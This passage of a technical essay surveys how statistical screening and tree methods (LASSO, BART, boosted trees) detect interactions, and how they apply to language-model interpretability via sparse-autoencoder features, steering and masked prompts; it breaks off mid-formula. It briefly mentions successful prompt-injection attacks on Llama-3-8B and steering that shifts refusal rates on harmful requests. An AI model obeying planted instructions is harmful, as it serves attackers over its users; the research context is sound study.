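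The lower-order terms in a staircase can be very weak. Tan and colleagues simulated the response x₁x₂ with up to 50 variables and 32,768 observations, and the amount of data CART needed grew exponentially with the number of variables. When they added 0.02x₁, a term that contributes 0.04 per cent of the variance, the exponential growth disappeared. But if a tree can reach an interaction only through a term with coefficient α, the required number of runs still grows at least as fast as 1/α², which is 2,500 for α = 0.02.

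An AND of many units is a staircase with low steps of this sort. For five units at p = 0.5, a single unit explains 1/31 of the variance. After the tree splits on one unit, each remaining unit explains 1/15 of the variance in the branch where the first is present. This share rises to 1/7 and then 1/3 with further splits on present units, and the last unit fully determines the response. A linear screen has to detect each unit from the 1/31 it explains before any split.

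Unlike CART, BART accepts changes at random, so it can keep a question about one member of an XOR pair, useless on its own, long enough to try the other member beneath it. Among the 13 variables that survived screening in the gallstone study, that would happen fairly often. Among 1,024 heads, a randomly chosen second question is about the right partner only once in a thousand tries. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier proof that BART's sampler is slow to move between different sets of trees and becomes greedier as the data grow, which causes trouble with XOR.

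Abbe and colleagues introduced the staircase property to study neural networks, not trees. They proved that wide two-layer networks, trained in small steps on fresh examples, learn almost all merged staircases from a number of examples proportional to d, and do not learn other functions at that rate. This does not show that trained networks mostly compute staircases, which trees could then recover, because the theorem covers only one training regime. In another, two-layer networks can learn XOR, which is not a merged staircase, from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Measurements of hierarchy in language models with masked prompts are more direct evidence.

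Parity is the extreme case. When it involves a few units out of many, a number of runs proportional to log d is enough to identify them, but the computation is hard. If an observed response were exactly a parity, a researcher could find the units by solving linear equations in which 1 + 1 = 0. Small influences from other units act as noise and ruin this method, and the remaining methods are close to trying every combination. For 1,024 heads, there are 178 million combinations of three and about nine trillion of five. A tree can test pairs or larger groups at each split, but Tan and colleagues estimate that each split takes computation proportional to n times d to the power k, where k is the size of the largest group tested.

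These obstacles apply to runs drawn at random. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) analyses greedy trees when the learner can query the function at any input, as a researcher with a network can. This matters a great deal for parity, because switching any one of the k units flips the response whatever the state of the others, while switching an irrelevant unit does not change it.

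## Simulations with a known answer

The theorems describe what each stage can lose in principle. In a simulation, researchers can count how often a method misses a real interaction or reports a false one, because they wrote the formula that generates the data. None of the simulations below uses the gallstone study's exact sequence, the adaptive LASSO followed by BART, so the evidence comes from tests of each stage and of similar combinations.

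### Why BART reports interactions that are not there

Du and Linero (2019), in *Interaction Detection with Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles*, generated 100 observations of 100 variables with the formula

$$f(x)=(x_1+x_3+x_5)+(x_2^2+x_4^2)+(x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_2x_3)$$

plus noise. They analysed the data with SBART, a version of BART that has smooth splits and a prior favouring models with few variables. In a typical run, SBART found the three real interactions and added a false one between x₂ and x₄. Both of these variables matter, and both interact with x₃, but they do not interact with each other.

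The false interaction comes from the prior, which penalises large trees but does not penalise putting two relevant variables into the same tree. Under the standard prior, about 40 per cent of trees have two or more splits. If each split picks at random among five relevant variables, two successive splits use x₂ and x₄ with probability 2/25. By a rough calculation, the chance that at least one of 50 trees contains this pair is then about 80 per cent, before the program has used any data. If the splits picked among all 100 variables, the chance would be 0.4 per cent.

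Screening therefore raises BART's prior probability of an interaction between any two remaining variables, because it shortens the list. With the 13 variables and 20 trees of the gallstone study, the same calculation gives each pair a prior probability of about 9 per cent, so a typical draw from the prior would contain about seven of the 78 pairs.

Fitting to the data corrects this only weakly, because a small false interaction in one tree hardly changes the predictions and other trees can compensate for it. Du and Linero note that theorems about BART's predictive accuracy typically guarantee only that the fitted model includes the true interactions, not that it excludes false ones.

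Du and Linero's fix, DP-Forests, sorts the trees into groups and gives each group its own short list of variables. One group might split only on x₁, and another only on x₂ and x₃. Two variables can then both be in the model without appearing in the same tree. A parameter α controls the length of the lists. As α approaches zero, each tree uses a single variable and the model becomes additive. As α grows, the model approaches ordinary BART. The model infers the number of groups from the data using a Dirichlet process, a standard prior for clustering.

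They compared the two methods on four designs, with 100 simulated datasets each:

| Design | Variables | Observations | Real interactions | False interactions per dataset, SBART | False interactions per dataset, DP-Forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five main effects, four of them curved, and two products | 50 | 300 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| The formula above | 100 | 100 | 3 | 1.43 | 0.24 |
| The same without its products | 100 | 100 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
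| Friedman function | 250 | 250 | 1 | 0.21 | 0 |

Neither method missed a real interaction in any design. The third row is the most worrying for using BART as a second stage, because the true function there is purely additive and SBART still reported two interactions on average. Iterative random forests, which look for combinations that recur across many trees, reported 6.6. DP-Forests took about twice as long as SBART. The two predicted about equally well, so comparing their prediction errors would not have revealed the false interactions.

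In *Discovering Interactions Using Covariate Informed Random Partition Models*, Page, Quintana and Rosner (2018) got much better results from the pair counts in *bartMachine*, the software used in the gallstone study. They simulated three categorical variables, two of which interacted, and applied a cut-off rule to the counts. BART detected the interaction in 99 per cent of datasets when it affected the average outcome, and never reported one when none existed. It missed the interaction when only the spread or shape of the outcome changed, as expected, because BART models the average.

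Another of Page and colleagues' designs had 21 variables and an outcome of 5x₁x₂ plus noise, with x₁ and x₂ distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. Neither has a main effect, so this is a continuous analogue of XOR. BART produced few false positives and detected the interaction more often than Page and colleagues' own method, which found it in about half the datasets. This supports the idea that BART's random search can find a pure interaction when there are only a few dozen variables.

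The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. In Page and colleagues' designs, only two variables affect the outcome, so two relevant variables can't form a false pair. Du and Linero's five relevant variables form ten pairs, at least seven of which are false in the second and third designs. A language model's behaviour probably depends on many units with main effects, which is closer to Du and Linero's case. But their variables are continuous and their data noisy. When units are either on or off, as in a removal experiment, trees with a single split can represent an additive response exactly, so false interactions may be rarer.

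### Choosing a cut-off for the scores

Kapelner and Bleich demonstrated their pair score on the Friedman function, a common test for tree methods:

$$y=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.5)^2+10x_4+5x_5+\varepsilon$$

Among ten variables, the pair x₁ and x₂ correctly ranked first by a wide margin. But a ranking does not provide a cutoff between real and spurious interactions, and the same problem was serious for single variables.

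Bleich, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Variable Selection for BART*, fitted BART to 250 observations of 40 variables unrelated to the outcome. Each variable should have received 1/40 of the splits, or 0.025, but some still received a much larger share after 12,000 draws. They then generated 100 such datasets and fitted BART 50 times to each. The shares varied more between datasets than between fits to the same data, so the main cause was chance patterns in the data. Averaging over repeated fits makes the shares more stable but cannot remove this error.

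The test in *bartMachine* refits BART to shuffled outcomes and offers three rules for selecting variables. The mildest rule selects a variable if its score on the real data exceeds nearly all its scores on the shuffled data. The strictest rule compares the real score with the highest score that any variable gets in each shuffle, and an intermediate rule adjusts for the average and spread of each variable's shuffled scores. For one yeast gene with about 40 candidate regulators, the mildest rule selected four, the intermediate rule selected two and the strictest rule selected one.

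Bleich and colleagues tested the rules on 50 datasets per setting, each with 250 observations and between 20 and 1,000 variables. On the Friedman function, where five variables matter, BART with a rule chosen by cross-validation had the best overall balance of hits and false alarms. On linear data, it competed well with the LASSO when few variables mattered, but did worse when 50 out of 500 did. The stricter rules worked best when few variables mattered. These tests concern single variables. *Variable Selection Using Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (Luo and Daniels, 2021) proposes two more importance scores for use with shuffling, which also concern single variables.

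Shuffling cannot be applied to pairs in the same way, because it removes the main effects along with the interactions. Two variables with strong main effects attract many splits and will often follow each other in a tree, so their pair score can easily exceed the shuffled level without any interaction. A researcher could instead fit an additive model, in which the variables matter but do not interact, generate artificial responses from it, and run BART on those. The resulting pair scores would show how much to expect from main effects alone.

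*Detecting interactions using Bayesian additive regression trees* (2024) extends BART-based selection from variables to interactions with a procedure called BARTselect. In simulations, it detected a high proportion of the true interactions across a range of settings. This is encouraging, but a high detection rate doesn't rule out false positives. SBART also missed no true interactions in Du and Linero's designs, and its weakness was that it reported false ones.

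A model can predict well without finding the interactions, so recovery of them has to be tested separately. Ye, Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Tailoring Bayesian Additive Regression Trees (BART) for environmental mixture studies*, simulated 15 correlated chemicals, five of which affected health, and repeated each setting 500 times. Their modified BART explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in the true response. One of their formulas includes a two-way and a three-way interaction, but the coefficients are so small that the two interactions together account for less than 2 per cent of the variance. A model that ignored both could therefore fit almost perfectly.

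### Interactions lost in the screening stage

*Two-step approach for assessing the health effects of environmental chemical mixtures* (Luo, Hudson and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest example of a lost interaction, using the two stages in the opposite order. Its method was developed for the Navajo Birth Cohort Study, which follows families living near abandoned uranium mines. A random forest first selects the chemicals that improve the forest's predictions, and the adaptive LASSO then estimates their effects and interactions. The paper compares this method with a one-step adaptive LASSO that starts from all the chemicals and all their pairwise products.

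One test used artificial data from a workshop of the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, with 500 observations, seven chemicals and a confounder. Five chemicals had effects, and the effect of X₅ was 4.5 times that of X₄. The random forest kept X₁, X₅ and X₇, and dropped the weaker X₂ and X₄. The one-step method correctly found interactions between X₄ and X₅, X₄ and X₇, and X₅ and X₇. The two-step method found none of these, but found another real one, between X₁ and X₇.

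Luo and colleagues suggest that the two-step model missed the three interactions because the forest had dropped X₄. That explains two of them, but the third is between X₅ and X₇, which both passed the screen, so the second stage must have missed it for some other reason. The two-step model still fitted almost as well as the one-step model, explaining 93.4 per cent of the variance compared with 94.5 per cent. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that there was little need for a screen with only eight variables.

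Screening did better in their larger test, which had 20 weakly correlated variables, 500 observations, six main effects and one interaction between X₁ and X₁₂. Both of these variables also had main effects, so the test satisfied strong heredity. The two-step method identified exactly the six main effects, whereas the one-step method added two false ones. The two-step method also found the interaction and had the lowest rate of false interactions. However, adding interaction terms raised the cross-validated error from 1.078 to 1.099 for the two-step method and from 1.095 to 1.206 for the one-step method. The false terms evidently increased the error more than the real one reduced it. When the correlations between variables reached 0.8, no method worked well. Luo and colleagues appear to have used one dataset per setting, so these results don't show how often each method recovers the true effects.

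Nzekwe and colleagues provide rates, from 100 simulated datasets of 500 observations per setting. One of the methods they tested was RAMP, a penalised regression that considers an interaction only after at least one of its variables has entered the model. They first used the formula

$$y=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.4x_3+0.3x_1x_2+\varepsilon$$

and RAMP's coverage, meant to be the share of true interactions found, was at least 0.99 with anything from 25 to 1,000 variables. When they removed the main effects of x₁ and x₂, coverage fell to 0.68 with 25 variables, 0.57 with 100 and 0.55 with 500. An ordinary LASSO given every variable and every product had a coverage of 1.00 in all three cases.

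The real loss was probably larger. The formula contains only one interaction, so a score that counted interactions alone would be 0 or 1 in each run, and its standard deviations would be larger than the published 0.241, 0.174 and 0.144. The published values fit almost exactly if the score is an average over two terms, x₃ and x₁x₂, and RAMP always found x₃. RAMP would then have found the interaction in only 36, 14 and 9 per cent of runs.

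The type of outcome also made a large difference. When Nzekwe and colleagues turned the first formula into a yes-or-no outcome, the LASSO's coverage with 25 variables fell from 1.00 to 0.46, and with 500 variables it was 0.13. The gallstone study had a yes-or-no outcome and only 319 people. Researchers studying a network can usually avoid this problem by recording the log-probability of an answer instead of whether it was correct.

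A linear screen would also fail on Du and Linero's formula. The variables x₂ and x₄ appear in it only as squares and in products, and all the variables are independent and symmetric around zero, so the true linear coefficients of x₂ and x₄ are exactly zero. Given enough data, the adaptive LASSO would discard both, and each of the three interactions involves x₂ or x₄. Du and Linero also screened the variables before running DP-Forests, but they used SBART, which kept the relevant ones almost without error. A linear screen could fail this way on activation strengths recorded on ordinary text, but not in the same way on units that are simply on or off, because squaring 0 or 1 doesn't change it.

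The Friedman function, by contrast, is an easy test for a linear screen. Averaged over x₂, the sine term rises from 0 to about 7 as x₁ increases and then falls slightly, so x₁ has a strong main effect, and by symmetry so does x₂. Bleich and colleagues were surprised that the LASSO recovered both variables and attributed the result to this particular formula. Success on the Friedman function is therefore weak evidence that a two-stage search can find interactions between variables that have no main effects.

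### Boosted trees, random forests and hierarchy

Boosted trees predict much better than random forests in one synthetic test, where the response depends on ten randomly chosen groups of five units, coded as +1 and −1. For every subset of each group, the response includes the product of the units in that subset, multiplied by a random coefficient between −1 and 1. Each five-way interaction therefore comes with all the main effects and smaller interactions of its members. Because boosted trees correct the errors of earlier ones, different trees can fit different groups. Each tree in a random forest has to model all ten groups at once, and averaging the trees does not divide the groups among them.

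This response is far from additive. Only 5 of the 31 products in each group are main effects, so a weighted sum of the units would explain about 16 per cent of the variance. However, the response has a staircase structure, so the boosted trees can find the main effects first and then build on them to find the interactions.

Boosted trees do badly on a second version of the test, which keeps only the ten five-way products. The response is much sparser, with ten terms instead of about 310, but each term is a parity of five units. When each unit is present half the time, a parity has no effects from single units or smaller groups for the trees to start from. Sparsity without hierarchy is therefore not enough for these trees. The comparison also included the LASSO and a small neural network, but not BART. BART would probably share boosted trees' advantage on sums of groups, because it also fits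 each tree to what the others leave unexplained.

A model that predicts well can still give misleading interactions if the researcher extracts them badly. Page and colleagues also tested XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, with a package that scores pairs of variables from the fitted trees. It detected the real interaction in 54 per cent of datasets and reported one in 27 per cent of the datasets that had none. On the same data, a linear regression with all pairwise products detected the real interaction in 100 per cent and reported a false one in 4 per cent, so a more flexible model had no advantage with three variables.

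### Networks with known circuits

Researchers have also built small transformers (the type of network behind language models) whose internal workings are known. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know what each part computes. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained so that chosen parts carry out a known algorithm. Both were built to test methods that search for the parts responsible for a behaviour, but no published study seems to have used either to test a sparse linear screen followed by a tree-based interaction search.

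A network with 12 attention heads has 4,096 combinations of kept and removed heads, so a researcher could run all of them on a given input and calculate every main effect and interaction exactly. The researcher could then give the two-stage search a few hundred of these runs and count the real interactions it found, the ones it missed and the false ones it reported. This test would work for any network with so few heads, even if nobody knew its circuit in advance.

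## Regressions on natural activations: selecting features that vary with behaviour

The most literal way to apply the gallstone procedure to a language model is to run the unaltered model on a few thousand ordinary prompts and record how active each SAE feature is and how the model behaves. A regression then finds the features that vary with the behaviour, but changing those features may not change the behaviour. In the most thorough test so far, the regression typically overstated the effect of such changes by a factor of more than twenty.

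### Three ways to select features

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, use about the simplest screen possible. They correlate each feature's activation while the model writes an answer with whether that answer is correct. This means about 426,000 correlations for Gemma-2 2B and about a million for Llama-3.1 8B, the two models they use. They keep only positively correlated features, usually the one with the highest correlation in each layer. This is Fan and Lv's correlation screen with a much stricter cut-off. Because a correlation needs only running totals, the whole procedure was fast, taking about nine minutes for 4,000 prompts on one graphics card.

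A feature has a separate activation at every token of the answer, but the correlation requires one number per answer. Cho and colleagues use the highest activation, because an average dilutes features that are active on only a few tokens. On a test of harmful requests, the unsteered model refused 45 per cent. Steering raised this to 68 per cent when they used the highest activation, and lowered it to zero when they used the average.

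The second stage of *CorrSteer* is an intervention rather than a tree search. One version steers with each selected feature and keeps only the features that improve on the unsteered model. In Llama, 24 of the 31 features passed for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, but only 5 of 31 passed for its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. So even the feature with the highest correlation in its layer often failed to help.

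The control experiments are less informative than they look. Gemma answered 6 per cent of MMLU questions correctly when steered with randomly chosen features, which Cho and colleagues describe as comparable to chance. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so the random features must have stopped the model from answering properly. The unsteered model is a better comparison. It scored 52.2 per cent, against 55.5 per cent with the selected features. Part of that gain may come from format. In one run, the unsteered model scored 55.4 per cent when forced to answer A, B, C or D, and steering gave 56.3. However, 89 per cent of the gain remained when Cho and colleagues left out all the features related to punctuation and formatting.

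*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) is the closest match to a screen followed by a LASSO. They assembled 113 datasets of texts with a yes-or-no label, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each dataset, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty. They compared these sparse probes with five methods that used the raw activations.

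The sparse probes gave no consistent advantage. When the researchers used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, they chose a sparse probe in 14 of the 113 cases, and average test performance was slightly worse than when sparse probes were excluded. Sparse probes also gave no consistent advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Probes with more features did better, so the useful information was not confined to a few features.

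A screen of this kind can select irrelevant features. In one dataset, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the eight features with the largest differences included one for mentions of living rooms and another for scientific equipment. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested the probe on texts in another language, it did better with the living-room feature alone than with all eight.

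Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses model-X knockoffs to limit the share of selected features that correlate with the response only by chance. The method generates an artificial copy of each feature, which has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the response. A LASSO-type regression then includes the originals and the copies together. The score W of a feature is the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its copy. For an irrelevant feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of scores below −t estimates how many irrelevant features score above t. The method picks the smallest threshold t that satisfies

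$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

where q is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using the very small model Pythia-70M. He tested the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768 in one layer, and 129 passed at q = 0.1. The guarantee requires copies that match the true distribution of the features. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a bell curve, but many SAE features are exactly zero on most inputs, so the real share of false discoveries may not be 10 per cent.

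A larger limitation is that the response variable was the human label of each review as positive or negative. A feature that passes the test carries information about sentiment, but the model may never use it. A second stage would also have many possible interactions to search, since the 129 selected features form 8,256 pairs.

### Trees fitted to SAE features

No published study seems to have fitted BART to SAE features. The nearest equivalent is *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which tries to detect answers that are not supported by the documents given to the language model. It screens the features by mutual information, a measure of dependence that also picks up curved relationships. It then fits a generalised additive model, which sums one flexible curve per feature. The additive model detected unsupported answers better than XGBoost or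 a small neural network, both of which can represent interactions.

That is mild evidence that the selected features predict unsupported answers in a nearly additive way. It is only mild because the screen tests one feature at a time, so it drops features that are predictive only in combination before XGBoost is fitted. A more restricted model can also perform better just because it overfits less. Kantamneni and colleagues also used XGBoost, but only on raw activations.

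A tree method can detect an interaction between two features only from examples where both are active, and natural text contains few of these. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, about 41 of 16,384 features are active on an average token. If features were independent, a typical pair would be active together on one token in 160,000. Related features occur together more often, and taking each feature's highest activation over a long text produces more joint cases, but some pairs never occur together. For those pairs, the data cannot show whether the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, so BART's estimate of the joint effect would come from its prior.

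### Feature splitting, absorption and unstable selection

In the gallstone data, body fat fell almost exactly as lean mass rose. SAE training produces many groups of related variables, in two ways.

Feature splitting happens when a larger SAE divides one feature of a smaller SAE into several narrower ones. A feature for European cities might become ten features, each for the cities of one country. Suppose a behaviour occurs exactly when a text mentions a European city, which 10 per cent of texts do. The broad feature has a correlation of 1 with the behaviour, but ten narrow features that each cover a different tenth of those texts have correlations of only 0.30. A screen could drop all ten, although together they predict the behaviour perfectly.

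Absorption happens because training penalises active features. Every mention of Paris is also a mention of a European city, so the SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the European-city direction into the Paris feature and leaving the European-city feature off. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) point out in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that splitting and absorption can leave a feature inactive on some of the cases that its label covers. A regression for the behaviour above would then need both features, and a reader might wrongly conclude that Paris matters in its own right.

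Some related features are near-duplicates, active on the same texts. Take the extreme case where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the response equals x₂. The formula

$$\hat y=a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2$$

then fits perfectly for every value of a. The LASSO penalty does not help to choose between them, because |a| + |1 − a| equals 1 for every a between 0 and 1. With real data, small chance differences between the two features decide the outcome, so a new sample of prompts can lead to a different selection. Adaptive weights make this worse, because they turn an accident of the first pass into the final answer. Correlations between relevant and irrelevant features can also violate the irrepresentable condition, on which the plain LASSO depends.

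*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) estimates how strong this dependence is in four models. It uses the variance inflation factor, the factor by which a variable's correlations with the others raise the variance of its estimated coefficient. Statisticians often treat values above 10 as a serious problem. Among features selected by an importance method, the median ranged from 78 to 142 across the four models, and at least 96 per cent of the features exceeded 10. A researcher would need roughly a hundred times as many prompts to estimate such a coefficient as precisely as if the features were independent.

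### Why natural text does not fix the effect of an intervention

More prompts reduce sampling error, but Guo and colleagues show that a regression can still mispredict the effect of changing a coordinate. Their simplest example again has two coordinates that are always equal, in a network that uses only the second. A regression of the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, so it predicts that adding 1 to that coordinate will raise the output by 1, when the actual effect is zero.

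Suppose one prompt has the activations (0, 0) and the output 0, and another has (3, 3) and the output 3. A network that uses only the first coordinate fits these data, as does one that uses only the second or one that averages the two. Adding 1 to the first coordinate alone would change their outputs by 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. More prompts cannot distinguish these networks as long as the two coordinates stay equal, so the researcher has to change one coordinate without the other.

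The general argument works the same way. Let F(x) be the network's response to activations x, let x₁ now stand for the activations on one observed prompt, and let v be a direction of length 1 in which the observed activations never vary. For any number t, define

$$F_t(x)=F(x)+t\,v^{\top}(x-x_1)$$

The added term is zero on every observed prompt, so F and the altered function give identical data. The effect of steering by one unit along v differs between them by t, which can be any number, positive or negative. A correlation, a LASSO coefficient, a knockoff score or a BART inclusion proportion depends only on the data, so it is the same for both. Steering along a direction that lies only partly outside the observed variation has the same problem.

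Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the activations within a group could vary in at most ten independent directions, out of several hundred or several thousand. In every model, the median share of a steering vector's length outside the observed variation was above 99.9 per cent. This figure partly reflects the small groups, since larger ones would cover more directions. The theorem also allows for networks that nobody would build, so we need measurements to know how wrong a regression is about real networks.

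### The gap in four language models

The experiment covered GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals and birthplaces, finding antonyms, identifying who receives an object in a sentence, and adding two numbers. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to evaluate them. The response variable was the log-probability of the correct answer.

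For each selected feature they fitted a probe, a regression of the response on how far the activations at the last token point in the feature's direction. The slope times the size of an intervention gives the probe's prediction. They compared it with the first-order effect,

$$\alpha(\Delta)=E\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big]$$

where H stands for the activations on a prompt, Δ for the change that the intervention makes to them, and ∇F for the gradient, the rate at which the response changes with each activation. One backward pass through the network, the calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every feature at once.

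The probe's prediction can differ from the first-order effect for three reasons:

- The response may be curved. If an activation is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the others, and the response is its cube, a straight line through the data has a slope of 1, but the local slope at both points is 3.
- Other activations may vary together with the feature in natural text and stay fixed during the intervention, as with the two equal coordinates.
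- The size of the change may vary with the network's sensitivity. Ablation changes nothing where a feature is inactive and a lot where it is strongly active. If the network is also more sensitive in the second case, the average change times the average sensitivity gives the wrong total.

The paper's example of the third error also shows a weakness of gradients. An activation is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the response is a quarter of its square. Setting the activation to zero lowers the response by 1 on half the prompts, so the true average effect is −0.5, as the probe predicts. The first-order effect computed from the gradient is −1, because the slope at 2 is steeper than the average slope between 2 and 0. When the probe and the gradient disagree, either may be wrong, and only actual interventions can show which.

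| Model | Selected feature–task pairs | Median first-order effect as a share of the probe coefficient | Ablations with the right sign, gradient | Ablations with the right sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

Sampling noise does not explain the small ratios in the third column. Guo and colleagues simulated the ratios that noise alone would produce if the true coefficient equalled the first-order effect. In 20,000 simulations per model, the median ratio was never as low as the observed one.

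The last two columns come from removing one feature at a time and measuring the result. The probes did worse than a coin toss, mainly because a prediction of zero counts as a miss. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there, even if the feature matters at an earlier token. This happened for about a third of the pairs in GPT-2 and the Gemma models. Where the probe and the gradient both predicted a non-negligible effect, they agreed on its sign for 217 of 331 pairs (66%). Probes that averaged over all positions did not miss these features, but their predictions were still typically 3 to 18 times as large as the first-order effect.

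Steering gave similar results. For very small steps, the gradient matched the measured change almost exactly in all 380 cases, which mostly confirms that it was calculated correctly, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny change. When the step was as large as the feature's highest activation in the evaluation prompts, the gradient was closer to the measured change than the probe was for at least 98 per cent of the pairs in the table. At five times that size, the gradient was wrong by more than half its own value for 65 to 74 per cent of the pairs, though it was still usually closer than the probe.

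Strong steering can even reverse an effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked features by how much more active they were when a model described itself in a characteristic vocabulary. One highly ranked feature in a small Qwen model was most active on statements such as "as an AI". The model produced such disclaimers in 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about its identity, and steering along the feature's direction did not produce more of them. At a moderate strength, the model switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of the answers were fully coherent. At a high strength, the disclaimers disappeared. A single regression coefficient cannot describe that response. The ranking was still useful, because suppressing the top feature in each of three models reduced use of the vocabulary to between 9 and 40 per cent of its usual rate.

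A feature that responds very selectively to one thing is not necessarily important either. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) examined features of GPT-2 small that respond to particular names, in sentences where the model has to say who receives an object. The more selective features tended to have less causal effect (correlation −0.56). Removing fifteen of them together left the model correct on 98 per cent of prompts. The sample is small, but the result suggests that ranking features by selectivity can put the less important ones first.

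A feature's effect can also depend on the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same features from Gemma-2-2B in many prompts and recorded how the scores of possible next words changed. Few features pushed those scores in one consistent direction. The most scattered effects came from features that help the model copy a word or follow a rule given in the prompt. Some of this scatter depends on the choice of response variable, since a copying feature raises the score of a different word in each prompt but could raise the log-probability of the correct answer in all of them. If the effects on the chosen response variable still differ in sign, they can cancel in the average over prompts, as they do under XOR.

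### Gradients as a screen

Gradients could replace the sparse regression as a first stage. They do not require the features to be independent, and they need only one backward pass per prompt, however many features the SAE has. Guo and colleagues tested this on 28 combinations of model and task. For each, they chose up to ten features with the largest combined first-order effect on one set of prompts, removed them all on held-out prompts, and measured the average change in the response.

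In all 28 cases, the sets selected by gradient had a larger effect than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficient. In Gemma-2-9B their average effect was 2.2 standard deviations of the response, compared with 0.03 for the sets with the largest probe coefficients. They had a larger effect in 24 of 28 cases than sets chosen by the difference in class averages, the method Kantamneni and colleagues use. They also had a larger effect in 23 cases than sets chosen by FDFI, the importance method that supplied the features in the table, but the overall difference was not statistically clear. FDFI, which is designed for correlated variables, also uses only natural activations, so selecting features from such data need not do as badly as a single-feature probe.

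A screen on natural activations can miss features that affect the output. For example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that FDFI ranked first changed this to 0.353, while removing the one it ranked 23rd changed it to 0.403, even though the second removal altered the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues chose the example by a rule that required gradient selection to do better on that task, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

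Gradient screening measures the effects of small changes to an intact network, so it can miss an OR pair, just as removing features one at a time does. Averaging gradients over runs with other features removed at random might reveal such pairs, but the removals would put the network into unusual states.

A sum of first-order effects also contains no interactions. Guo and colleagues removed whole sets of features and measured how far the result departed from that sum, and how much of the departure came from interactions between features. They had predicted in advance that interactions would account for more than half of the departure in at least three of the four models, but this was true only of Gemma-2-9B. In the other models, much of the departure presumably came from the curvature of each feature's own effect, which a statistical model can capture without interaction terms.

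## Randomly masked prompts and boosted trees

A researcher who wants to know which words of a prompt drive an answer can vary the words herself. She can run the model a few thousand times, using a separate coin toss for each word in each run to decide whether to keep or hide it. As with the random removal of attention heads, the words then vary independently, so none can act as a proxy for another, and more runs bring each estimated main effect closer to its true value.

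### A LASSO on prompts with missing sentences

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses such runs to trace a statement in a model's answer to the sentences in the supplied text that caused it. It deletes each sentence with probability one half and records the probability that the model still gives the original statement. It then fits a LASSO to the log-odds of that probability and uses each sentence's coefficient as its score.

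In one example, 32 runs were enough for the LASSO to handle a text of 98 sentences, because the behaviour was sparse. An ordinary regression would have needed far more. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of the statement by a factor of at least two, and they usually found only a handful of relevant sentences, even in long texts. The example was also nearly additive. Two sentences were mainly responsible, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each.

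The scale of the response affects how additive a behaviour looks. Suppose the log-odds of a statement are −4 with neither of two sentences in the prompt, −1 with either one, and 2 with both. Each sentence then adds 3, whether or not the other is present. The corresponding probabilities are 0.02, 0.27 and 0.88. On the probability scale, each sentence alone adds 0.25 but both together add 0.86, far more than the 0.50 expected without an interaction. A researcher can sometimes remove an interaction by choosing a better scale.

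In tests on two language models and three datasets, scores from 32 runs matched or beat those based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning, or deleting one sentence at a time. The method also works well when one passage dominates. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B that used an instruction planted in the text, that instruction received the highest score. However, a LASSO cannot represent a sentence whose effect depends on another sentence.

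### The Fourier coefficients of two words

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a dependence with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods assign a positive score to both "never" and "fails", although hiding "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative.

Suppose the model's score for positive sentiment is 2 with both words, −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails", and 1 with neither. A Fourier transform rewrites these four numbers as four weights, one for each possible set of words. For n units, the general formulas are

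$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}f(S),\qquad f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

where S is the set of units left in place, f(S) the response, and |S∩T| the number of units in T that are in place. The left-hand formula averages the response over all masks, with a plus sign when an even number of T's units are present and a minus sign when the number is odd. The result, F(T), is the Fourier coefficient of T. For the two words,

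$$
\begin{aligned}
F(\varnothing)&=\tfrac14(1-1-2+2)=0\\
F(\text{never})&=\tfrac14(1+1-2-2)=-0.5\\
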